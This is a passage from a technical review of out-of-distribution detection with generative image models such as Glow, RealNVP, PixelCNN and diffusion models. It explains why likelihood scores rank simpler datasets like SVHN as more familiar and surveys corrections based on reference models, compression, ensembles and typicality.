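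The table gives the average loss, in bits per dimension, for two pairs of datasets. An image's loss in bits per dimension is $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ divided by its number of pixel values. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in the same format as MNIST's handwritten digits.

| Glow trained on | Evaluated on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
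| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held-out images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, held-out images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, held-out images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, held-out images | 1.262 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between held-out photographs and house numbers comes to about 3,300 bits per image. Memorisation has a much smaller effect, since training and held-out photographs differ by only 0.078 bits per dimension.

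The whole histogram of SVHN losses lies lower, so a few extreme images do not explain the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, also gave SVHN a lower loss than its own data. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave a much lower loss to SVHN than to its own data, and a slightly lower loss to both CIFAR datasets. SVHN had the lower loss throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference.

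The inversion disappeared when they swapped the datasets. A Glow trained on SVHN had a higher loss on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, as detection requires. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) measured this asymmetry for Glow and for RealNVP, an earlier flow, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. The table gives the models' AUROCs in per cent, with likelihood as the score. NotMNIST contains letters in various typefaces.

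| Training data | OOD data | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 52.9 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 72.1 | 80.2 |
| MNIST | NotMNIST | 99.99 | 100.0 |

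Difficulty explains the asymmetry in these results. If the loss measured familiarity, detection should be easy in both directions, because house numbers and photographs differ by about the same amount whichever the model is trained on. When the training images are the simpler set, the OOD images are both unfamiliar and hard to predict, and both raise the loss. When the training images are the more complex set, the OOD images are unfamiliar but easier to predict, so the two effects oppose each other. The near-perfect scores of models trained on SVHN or MNIST are therefore weak evidence that the loss measures familiarity, because a score that measured only difficulty would do equally well there.

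The table also shows that inversion affects a minority of pairs. For each flow, three of the ten pairs fall below 50%, and in all three the OOD images are digits. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), however, describes inversion as affecting the majority of OOD data.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tested two extreme inputs. Images of random pixels, which are close to the coloured static that Bishop's uniform assumption implies, had a loss of 15.773 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. A loss this high makes them easy to detect. A plain grey image had a loss of 0.589, far below the average for any dataset they tested. A detector that relied on this loss would rate the grey image as more typical of CIFAR-10 than the dataset's own photographs.

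*OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) again found that Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA give SVHN the higher likelihood. Diffusion models can fail in the same way, as Ding and colleagues' test on pixels showed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) used the variational bound of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 as the score and obtained an AUROC of 0.091 against SVHN. It computed the score on the CIFAR-10 training images, so any memorisation would have raised the AUROC. The severity varies between experiments. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) used a diffusion likelihood as a baseline, which reached 0.545 on the same pair, slightly better than chance.

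### Images that sit inside the training distribution

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused SVHN's higher likelihood. The codes of SVHN images had a slightly lower Gaussian density than those of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but their volume terms were much larger and outweighed the difference. To test this explanation, they replaced the scaling steps in Glow with plain shifts, which made the volume term the same for every input, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

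This simpler model also allowed a rough calculation. Suppose the training distribution $P$ and the OOD distribution $Q$ have the same mean $x_0$, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$. Expanding the log-density to second order around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)] \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\Big].$$

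If the log-density curves downwards at $x_0$, as at a peak, then data with less variance have a higher average likelihood. For the constant-volume Glow, the right-hand side becomes a weighted sum over the three colour channels, and the weights depend on the model's parameters but are never negative. SVHN has a lower measured variance than CIFAR-10 in every channel (49.6 against 61.9, 52.7 against 59.2 and 53.6 against 68.1), so the formula predicts an inversion whatever the parameters are.

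Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller spread. This is a high-dimensional version of the case in which OOD numbers have the same mean as ID numbers and half their standard deviation. If they are right, moving all pixel values towards mid-grey should raise the likelihood, because it reduces the variance of the dataset. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and the likelihood rose for both.

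The calculation has weaknesses, and Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. It is accurate only near the mean image, and real images lie far from it. The means are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 levels on the 256-level pixel scale. The derivation also ignores the derivatives of the networks that compute the shifts, which are the nonlinear part of the flow. Perhaps most importantly, it treats pixels as uncorrelated. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and a model can lower its loss a great deal by using one to predict the other.

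### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked at how flows make use of these correlations. Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves $x_A$ unchanged, and transforms $x_B$ using a scale $s$ and a shift $t$ that a network computes from $x_A$:

$$x_B \;\mapsto\; \big(x_B + t(x_A)\big)\odot e^{\,s(x_A)}.$$

The layer's contribution to the volume term is the sum of the values in $s$, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies $x_B + t(x_A)$, which moves the code away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers its density. The layer can use a large scale without lowering the density much only if $x_B + t(x_A)$ is close to zero, so $-t(x_A)$ must predict $x_B$ well. The likelihood of an image is therefore high when some of its pixels predict the rest.

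A simplified case with one layer and one pixel shows how strongly the loss depends on prediction error. If the prediction error is $r$ and the layer's log-scale is $s$, the pixel adds $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2e^{2s} - s$ to the loss, apart from a constant. This is smallest when $s = -\log|r|$, where it equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \log|r|$. Halving the error therefore lowers the loss by $\log 2$, or one bit. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about one bit per dimension, as would be expected if the errors on house numbers were about half as large as those on photographs.

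Images are usually split in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel in $x_B$ has its immediate neighbours in $x_A$. In almost any structured image, neighbouring pixels have similar colours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on FashionMNIST and displayed its layers' outputs. The networks predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits easily, as they did for clothing, although the training data contained no digits. The scales were largest in backgrounds and other patches of a single colour, which make up most of a simple image.

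The flow also had another way of predicting pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard with a split into top and bottom halves, where neighbouring pixels are of little use. The first layer predicted the bottom half from the top half poorly, but the second layer reproduced the top half almost perfectly from the bottom half, even for handwritten digits. A network trained on clothing could not infer the top of a digit from its bottom. The second layer succeeded because the first had encoded information about the top half in the values it gave to the bottom half, and the second decoded it. A flow that passes information between layers like this can achieve a high likelihood on many kinds of image without learning what they depict.

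If these shortcuts cause the inversion, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers so they could not simply copy their input to their output. On FashionMNIST, the likelihood of MNIST digits fell below that of clothing, which stayed about the same. The effect was weaker on CelebA, where the ranking improved but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood than the faces. Local prediction therefore explains a good part of the inversion in these flows, but perhaps not all of it.

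Flows do not fail at out-of-distribution detection for lack of capacity. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, it separated the two datasets cleanly. But a flow trained to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so the training did not generalize to other data.

They also prove that the training loss alone cannot determine which inputs a model treats as OOD. For any model with a bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, there is another model with the same density at every training image, and hence the same training loss, but with arbitrarily high density at the OOD images. The proof draws tiny balls around the training images that together contain at most half of the model's probability, then moves the probability outside the balls to small regions around the OOD images.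 The architecture and the training procedure determine which of these models training produces. In this account, "difficulty" is relative to a particular kind of network, and different inputs might be easy for another architecture.

### Entropy and divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an explanation that does not depend on the architecture. Write $q$ for the density of the OOD distribution $Q$. For any input, $-\log p_\theta(x)$ equals $-\log q(x)$ plus $\log\big(q(x)/p_\theta(x)\big)$. Averaging over inputs from $Q$ gives

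$$\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H[Q] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

The entropy $H[Q]$ is the average loss of a perfect model, one that knows the OOD distribution $Q$ exactly. It measures how unpredictable the OOD inputs are to that model, and it does not depend on the trained model $P_\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss from using $P_\theta$ instead of the perfect model, and it is the only one of the two terms that measures how badly $P_\theta$ fits the OOD inputs.

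The same equation holds for the training distribution $P$, so the average OOD loss minus the average ID loss is

$$\big(H[Q]-H[P]\big) + \big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)\big).$$

Detection needs this difference to be positive. If the model is good, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is close to zero, and the second bracket is positive for any $Q$ that differs clearly from $P$. But when the OOD data have much lower entropy than the ID data, the first bracket can be negative enough to make the whole difference negative. This can happen even if $P_\theta$ models $P$ perfectly, in which case further training would not remove the inversion.

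Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two parts, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained Glow on SVHN and on MNIST, so their published losses allow a rough estimate. The loss of a model trained on $Q$ can serve as an estimate of the entropy of $Q$. In the table, the "difference in difficulty" is the difference between the two datasets' losses, each under a model trained on that dataset. The "mismatch" is the extra loss that the OOD images have under the ID model compared with their own model.

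| ID data | OOD data | Difference in difficulty | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −1.407 | +0.332 | −1.075 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | −1.696 | +0.571 | −1.125 |

The mismatch is positive in both rows, so the ID model fits the OOD images worse than a model trained on them does. But the mismatch offsets only about a quarter of the difference in difficulty for SVHN and a third for MNIST. These figures approximate true entropies, because every model's loss includes its own errors. If all Glows share the biases that Kirichenko and colleagues describe, a Glow trained on photographs may fit SVHN unusually well, and the mismatch would be larger for some other type of model.

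The decomposition concerns averages, while a detector has to rank individual inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem connect the two with Chebyshev's inequality. Let $\mu$ be the amount by which the mean ID loss exceeds the mean OOD loss, and let $s^2$ be the sum of the variances of the two losses. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \;\le\; \frac{s^2}{\mu^2}.$$

When the losses are inverted and $\mu = 4s$, the AUROC is at most 0.06, close to the flows' AUROC on SVHN. This bound is loose. If the losses are normally distributed, $\mu = 1.55\,s$ is enough for an AUROC of 0.06.

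Difficulty is less clearly defined for a single image, because an image has no entropy of its own and could be a draw from many different distributions. If $Q$ always returns the plain grey image, then $Q$ has zero entropy, and the image's whole loss of 0.589 bits per dimension is divergence. But that loss is only about a sixth of an average photograph's, because $Q$ contains a single image that is easy to predict.

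Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also point out a limit to their explanation. If the distributions of photographs and house numbers do not overlap, a perfect model of photographs would give house numbers a density of zero and an infinite loss. Real models give them a finite and rather low loss, so an imperfect fit may be part of the problem. The decomposition also does not apply directly to models that place all their probability on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of images.

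### The same problem in the denoising loss

Chen and colleagues' equation already splits the flow-matching loss on OOD inputs into difficulty and mismatch. Javid and colleagues derive a similar split for diffusion models and turn it into a condition for inversion. They measure the error on the clean input instead of the noise, which at a fixed noise level only rescales the loss. Let $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t\epsilon$ be the noised input. The ideal denoiser for the training distribution predicts $\mathbb{E}_P[x \mid x_t]$, the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by their probability under $P$. Let $\Delta(t)$ be its average squared error on inputs from $Q$ minus its average squared error on inputs from $P$, so that a negative value is an inversion. Their Proposition 1 states that

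$$\Delta(t) = \underbrace{V_Q(t) - V_P(t)}_{\text{denoisability gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_t^4}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_t}\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x_t) - \nabla\log q_t(x_t)\big\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Here $V_P(t)$ is the variance of the clean input given the noised one, summed over coordinates and averaged over inputs from $P$, and $V_Q(t)$ is the same quantity for $Q$. Each is the lowest error any denoiser can achieve on that distribution, so the gap is negative when OOD inputs are inherently easier to denoise.

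The mismatch term is the Fisher divergence from Chen and colleagues' equation with a different weight, so it cannot be negative. Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the densities of the noised ID and OOD inputs. An ideal denoiser moves a noised input along the gradient of the log-density, which the diffusion literature calls the score. If the gradients of $\log p_t$ and $\log q_t$ differ, the ID denoiser moves OOD inputs in the wrong direction.

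The proof starts from the ideal denoiser for $Q$, which predicts the mean of $x$ given $x_t$. Its error averages to zero at each $x_t$, so the error is uncorrelated with the difference between the two denoisers' predictions. The ID denoiser's squared error on $Q$ is therefore $V_Q(t)$ plus the mean squared difference between the predictions. Subtracting the ID error $V_P(t)$ gives the proposition. An inversion occurs when OOD inputs are easier to denoise by enough that $V_P(t) - V_Q(t)$ exceeds this mean squared difference.

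The terms are easy to calculate for one-dimensional Gaussian data. Let the ID data have mean 0 and variance 1, and let signal and noise both have weight one half, so $x_t = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon$. The ideal ID denoiser then returns $x_t$ as its estimate of $x$. Its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}x$, and the expected squared error for a given $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{4}(1+x^2)$. This averages 0.50 over ID inputs.

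Now let the OOD data have mean 0 and variance 0.1. The ID denoiser's average error on them is $\tfrac{1}{4}(1+0.1) = 0.275$, so it does better on the OOD data than on its own training distribution. For data with variance $v$, the smallest possible error at this noise level is $v/(v+1)$, which is 0.5 for the ID data and 0.091 for the OOD data. The denoisability gap is therefore −0.409. The mismatch is the actual error minus the smallest possible error, 0.275 − 0.091 = 0.184, which is less than half the size of the gap.

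With an OOD variance of 4, the ID denoiser's average error is 1.25 and detection works. The OOD data are now harder to denoise, so both terms are positive. The next table compares these terms with the entropy and divergence terms for the exact negative log-likelihood, in natural-log units.

| Loss | OOD variance | Difference in difficulty | Mismatch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.1 | −0.409 | +0.184 | −0.225 |
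| Denoising | 4 | +0.300 | +0.450 | +0.750 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.1 | −1.151 | +0.701 | −0.450 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 4 | +0.693 | +0.807 | +1.500 |

Both losses rise with distance from zero, so they have the same AUROC, which is 0.195 when the OOD variance is 0.1 and 0.705 when it is 4. The inversion gets much worse with more dimensions. If each input has 100 independent coordinates of this kind, the sum of their squares is about 100 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 14, and about 10 for OOD inputs with variance 0.1. The two groups almost never overlap, so the AUROC is practically zero. A modest advantage per pixel can likewise add up to the very low AUROCs that flows have on images.

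Javid and colleagues separate unfamiliarity from smaller variance with a case in which the OOD data are a rotated copy of multidimensional Gaussian ID data. The two datasets are equally easy to denoise, so the denoisability gap is zero. Only the mismatch remains, so the OOD inputs never have the lower average error.

To test whether real images behave like the first example, Javid and colleagues examined the two dataset pairs in their benchmark with the strongest inversion, which used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. They replaced the ideal denoisers with trained ones, one for each ID dataset and one for SVHN. They measured $V_Q(t)$ as the SVHN denoiser's error on SVHN, and the mismatch as the squared difference between the ID and SVHN denoisers' outputs on the same noised images.

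SVHN was easier to denoise at every noise level Javid and colleagues tested, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. The sum of the two estimated terms was within 8.3% of the observed difference in error, and within 1.3% where the noise was at most about a third as strong as the signal. The proposition assumes ideal denoisers, and this agreement suggests that trained ones come close enough for the explanation to apply. But the researchers chose these pairs because they show the inversion, so the test shows why the loss fails on them but provides little evidence of how often it fails.

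OOD inputs can also have lower loss without being simpler in the everyday sense. In another of Javid and colleagues' examples, the ID data lie on two parallel sheets, and the OOD data lie on a third sheet halfway between them, with the same spread within the sheet. When the noise is strong compared with the distance between the ID sheets, a noised input could have come from either one, so the denoiser's best prediction is somewhere in the middle, which is wrong for ID inputs and nearly right for OOD inputs. With less noise, the denoiser can identify the correct sheet, and the OOD inputs then have the higher error.

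Chen and colleagues' equation suggests that light noise is risky because difficulty dominates the loss at that level. But when the data form separate clusters, heavy noise can cause an inversion that light noise would avoid. Choosing a good noise level for a detector built on the denoising loss would therefore require knowing something about the structure of its training data.

Defenders of the loss reply that these failures come from training on pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues' own experiments offer some support for this. Training a RealNVP on an ImageNet classifier's features instead of pixels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 6% to 73%.

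## The case for comparing the loss with a reference

If a raw loss mixes an input's difficulty with its unfamiliarity, the natural repair is to estimate the difficulty separately and subtract it. The estimate usually comes from a reference model $p_0$ that does not specialise in the training distribution. The corrected score is

$$S(x) = -\log p_\theta(x) - \big(-\log p_0(x)\big) = \log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)},$$

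the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. House numbers have a low loss under a model of photographs, but they have a low loss under almost any model of images, so the difference between the two losses need not be low.

On average, the subtraction removes the difficulty exactly. The entropy of the OOD data is part of both losses and cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0).$$

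The average is positive if the reference fits the OOD inputs better than the trained model does. For ID inputs, the average is over $P$ instead of $Q$, and it is negative for a good model. The correction can also do harm if the reference fits OOD inputs much worse than ID inputs, because subtracting its loss then lowers the OOD scores by more than the inputs' difficulty justifies.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, $S$ is optimal when the reference is the OOD distribution. The raw loss corresponds to Bishop's assumption that OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, so choosing a reference replaces that assumption with another.

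### Models of the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in bacterial DNA, where a classifier will be given DNA from bacteria that were undiscovered when it was trained. They used 250-letter fragments from ten genera known before 2011 as ID data and fragments from 60 genera discovered after 2016 as OOD test data. They trained a network to predict each letter from the preceding ones. Its loss had an AUROC of only 0.626, partly because it depended heavily on the share of letters that are G or C. That share varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria, and unrelated bacteria can have the same share.

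Their remedy treats an input as a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. The reference is a second network of the same design, trained on corrupted copies of the training data in which a random fraction $\mu$ of the letters or pixel values has changed. The right amount of corruption destroys the characteristic patterns but keeps the overall composition. If both networks fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels:

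$$S(x) \approx \log p_0(x_S) - \log p_\theta(x_S).$$

Nobody has to work out which parts of an input are background.

The correction raised the AUROC on DNA to 0.755, compared with 0.697 for the best of the other methods tested. It also tended to be better at detecting genera that were genetically further from the training genera, as a familiarity score should be. The correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.28 for an ensemble of classifiers.

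The gains on images were much larger. The AUROC on MNIST digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for a PixelCNN++ (a later version of PixelCNN) trained on FashionMNIST, and the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.095 to 0.931 for one trained on CIFAR-10. The background is easy to identify in FashionMNIST, and the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood.

The weak point is the choice of corruption. Ren and colleagues tuned $\mu$ and a penalty on the network's weights using a third dataset, such as the letters of NotMNIST when the test was on MNIST digits. Across the nine settings they tried, the AUROC on NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798. They also tuned without any real OOD data, using clothing images with 2% of the pixels changed as substitutes. The setting selected this way had an AUROC of 0.958 on the digits, but in the tuning results for NotMNIST it scored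 0.414. Someone with only ID data would therefore have chosen a detector that worked well on digits but did worse than chance on letters.

### Compressed size

A lossless compressor can serve as a reference without any training. Any such compressor implies a probability of $2^{-n}$ for an input that it stores in $n$ bits. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, therefore subtracted an image's compressed size $L(x)$ from its loss, with both in bits per dimension:

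$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x).$$

They had found that compressed size and log-likelihood were close to interchangeable. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between them was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. With compressed size alone as the score, the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 was 0.077. Glow's loss gave 0.083, so an ordinary image compressor fails here in almost exactly the same way as the deep model.

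A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Serrà and colleagues took images of random pixels and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, until each image had a single colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the blocks grew, although none of the images resembled a photograph.

With the FLIF compressor, the corrected score raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 on the CelebA portraits. But the result depends on the compressor. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues suggest that better compressors give a more reliable score, and FLIF almost always produced the smallest files. On SVHN, however, JPEG2000 did better than FLIF, with an AUROC of 0.974.

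Their figures for near-OOD data are also too favourable, because the ID scores come from the model's training images. Glow's corrected score separated held-out CIFAR-10 images from the training images with an AUROC of 0.618, compared with 0.564 for its raw loss. Some of the 0.736 they report for CIFAR-100 must therefore reflect memorisation. The correction makes this problem worse because it removes the large differences in difficulty between images, which makes the small effect of memorisation easier to detect.

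### Models of images in general

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, used a generative model of images in general as the reference. They trained it on the 80 million pictures of Tiny Images and fine-tuned a copy on the ID data. (The ratio of a fine-tuned language model to its base model follows the same idea.)

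The argument for using a neural network as the reference is that the training data have little effect on how a model ranks images. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images produced likelihoods with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. Small Glows that processed only patches of 8 by 8 pixels agreed almost as closely with the full models. Schirrmeister and colleagues also combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The combined image showed the objects from the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the other. Most of the loss therefore depends on texture and smoothness, and subtracting the reference's loss is meant to expose the small remainder, which contains anything specific to CIFAR-10.

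The table gives AUROC in per cent for a Glow trained on the ID data, using held-out ID images and four choices of reference. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

| ID data | OOD data | No reference | PNG size | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 74.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 8.8 | 75.4 | 93.9 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 69.3 | 83.6 | 89.2 | 16.8 |
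| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 53.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 10.3 | 68.4 | 87.4 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 49.2 | 44.1 | 52.8 | 54.2 |

A general Glow improves every row, but correcting with the other two references can fail. With SVHN as ID data, the raw loss already detects photographs almost perfectly, and subtracting the PNG size lowers the score by 24 points. PNG presumably wastes more bits on photographs than on house numbers, so the correction overestimates how difficult photographs are. Schirrmeister and colleagues note that both earlier groups tested their corrections only on pairs where the raw loss does badly. That is slightly unfair to Serrà and colleagues, who also tested on random static, but this was the only OOD set that the raw loss detected well for their CIFAR-10 models.

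The general PixelCNN++ fails for a related reason. It predicts CIFAR images much better than Glow does, but its advantage on SVHN is smaller, so subtracting its loss from Glow's gives the ID CIFAR images higher scores than the SVHN images. When the ID model was also a PixelCNN++, the same reference gave an AUROC of 94.4 on SVHN. A reference has to share the trained model's biases, as Kirichenko and colleagues' work on flows would suggest.

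Near-OOD data remain difficult to detect even with a matched reference. CIFAR-100 was drawn from Tiny Images, so Tiny Images is about as suitable as a reference can be when CIFAR-100 is the OOD dataset. The AUROC is still only 66.8, and it falls to 52.8 when the in-distribution and OOD datasets are swapped.

The choice of reference mattered in a test on medical images. Schirrmeister and colleagues used one type of brain MRI scan as ID data and three other types as OOD data. The raw likelihood had an AUROC of 53.3. Subtracting the loss of the general Glow raised it to 68.3. The best reference, which was trained on all four types of scan, including the OOD types, raised it to 78.3.

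Developers can also build the guess into the training instead of the score. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the CIFAR-10 model with Tiny Images as example outliers and an extra loss term that lowered the outliers' likelihood. This model's raw loss, with nothing subtracted, had an AUROC of 95.5 on SVHN and 84.9 on CIFAR-100. For anyone who has a suitable collection of general images, using it in training this way seems better than using it for the ratio, at least on near-OOD data.

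### One part of the loss as a reference for another

Some corrections need no second model because they remove the part of a model's own loss that mostly reflects difficulty. Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of contributions from three image scales. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the first two contributions dominate the total and are very similar across models trained on different data. Using only the last and coarsest scale raised the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 8.8 to 92.9. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60.0, below the 66.8 of the ratio.

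For a diffusion model, the natural division is by noise level. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, observed that image complexity affects the error most at light noise, which fits Chen and colleagues' equation for flow matching. Let $\mathcal{L}^{<k}$ be the average denoising error over noise steps below $k$, and $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$ the average over all $T$ steps. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio is

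$$\mathrm{CCLR} = \mathcal{L}^{<k} - \mathcal{L}^{<T},$$

and a low value counts as evidence that the input is OOD. The full average already includes the steps below $k$, so one can rewrite the ratio as

$$-\mathrm{CCLR} = \Big(1 - \frac{k}{T}\Big)\big(\mathcal{L}^{\ge k} - \mathcal{L}^{<k}\big).$$

An image therefore looks OOD when its error at heavy noise is large compared with its error at light noise. (The implementation differs slightly, because it combines repeated light-noise errors in a nonlinear way.)

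With a model trained on FashionMNIST, the full denoising loss detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.784, and the ratio reached 1.000 for every $k$ up to a third of $T$. This pair suits the method well because MNIST digits had lower error than FashionMNIST images at light noise and higher error at heavy noise, so the difference between the light-noise and heavy-noise errors separates the datasets better than either error alone.

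The result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is harder to interpret. Goodier and Campbell report an AUROC of 0.941 for the full loss and between 0.947 and 0.964 for the ratio, which would make the correction almost unnecessary. But their plot of the average losses shows SVHN below CIFAR-10 at all noise levels, which should give an AUROC well below 0.5. A reversed sign would explain the discrepancy. The full loss would then have an AUROC of 0.059, close to what flows achieve on this pair, and the correction would help much more than the reported figures suggest.

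The ratio raises the scores of simple images because it subtracts their error at light noise, which is low. This helps when the ID images are more complex than the OOD images, as in both of these pairs, but it could hurt when they are simpler, a case that the raw loss handles well.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, compared a model with other models trained on the same data. Their score is based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

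$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where the mean and variance run over an ensemble of separately trained models, and a low value suggests an OOD input. The training data constrain what the models do with similar inputs, so their likelihoods should agree there. On other inputs the likelihoods depend more on the random starting point, and the variance term penalises the disagreement.

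With five Glows trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 7.5% to 100% on SVHN and from 75.6% to 99.7% on CelebA. It stayed at chance for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs.

Choi and colleagues did not expect the method to work this well. In a toy experiment, they fitted ten Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian, and WAIC was highest at the centre, where samples almost never fall. Glow maps house numbers closer to the centre than it maps photographs, so by the same reasoning WAIC should fail on house numbers.

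Other researchers did not obtain the published results for WAIC. In Ren and colleagues' test with five PixelCNN++ models, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.146 on SVHN, only slightly better than the 0.095 of a single model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, also report that they could not replicate them.

A rough calculation suggests why the outcome might be so unstable. In Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about 2,290 nats per image. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) The variance term is in squared nats. If all the models assigned the same log-likelihood to each CIFAR-10 image, a standard deviation of 48 nats between models on SVHN would be enough to cancel the gap, since $48^2 \approx 2{,}300$. That is only about 0.02 bits per dimension,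 so minor differences in training could decide whether the method works. If the same formula were computed in bits per dimension, the standard deviation would have to be about one bit per dimension, some fifty times as much.

### The typical set

The position that the toy experiment exposed, where a point has high density but samples never occur, is normal in high dimensions. A standard Gaussian with $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, makes a convenient example. The loss of a point $x$ is

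$$-\log p(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

For samples from this distribution, $\|x\|^2$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The average loss is therefore $d/2 = 1{,}536$ nats above the loss at the origin. The standard deviation of the loss is $\sqrt{d/2} \approx 39$ nats, so the loss at the origin is about 39 standard deviations below the average.

In practice, samples never fall near the origin because there is so little space there. Nearly all lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. At half that distance, the density is $e^{1152}$ times higher, but a shell of equal thickness has about $e^{2129}$ times less volume, so it contains roughly $e^{977}$ times less probability. A detector that flags only high losses would treat the origin as the most familiar input.

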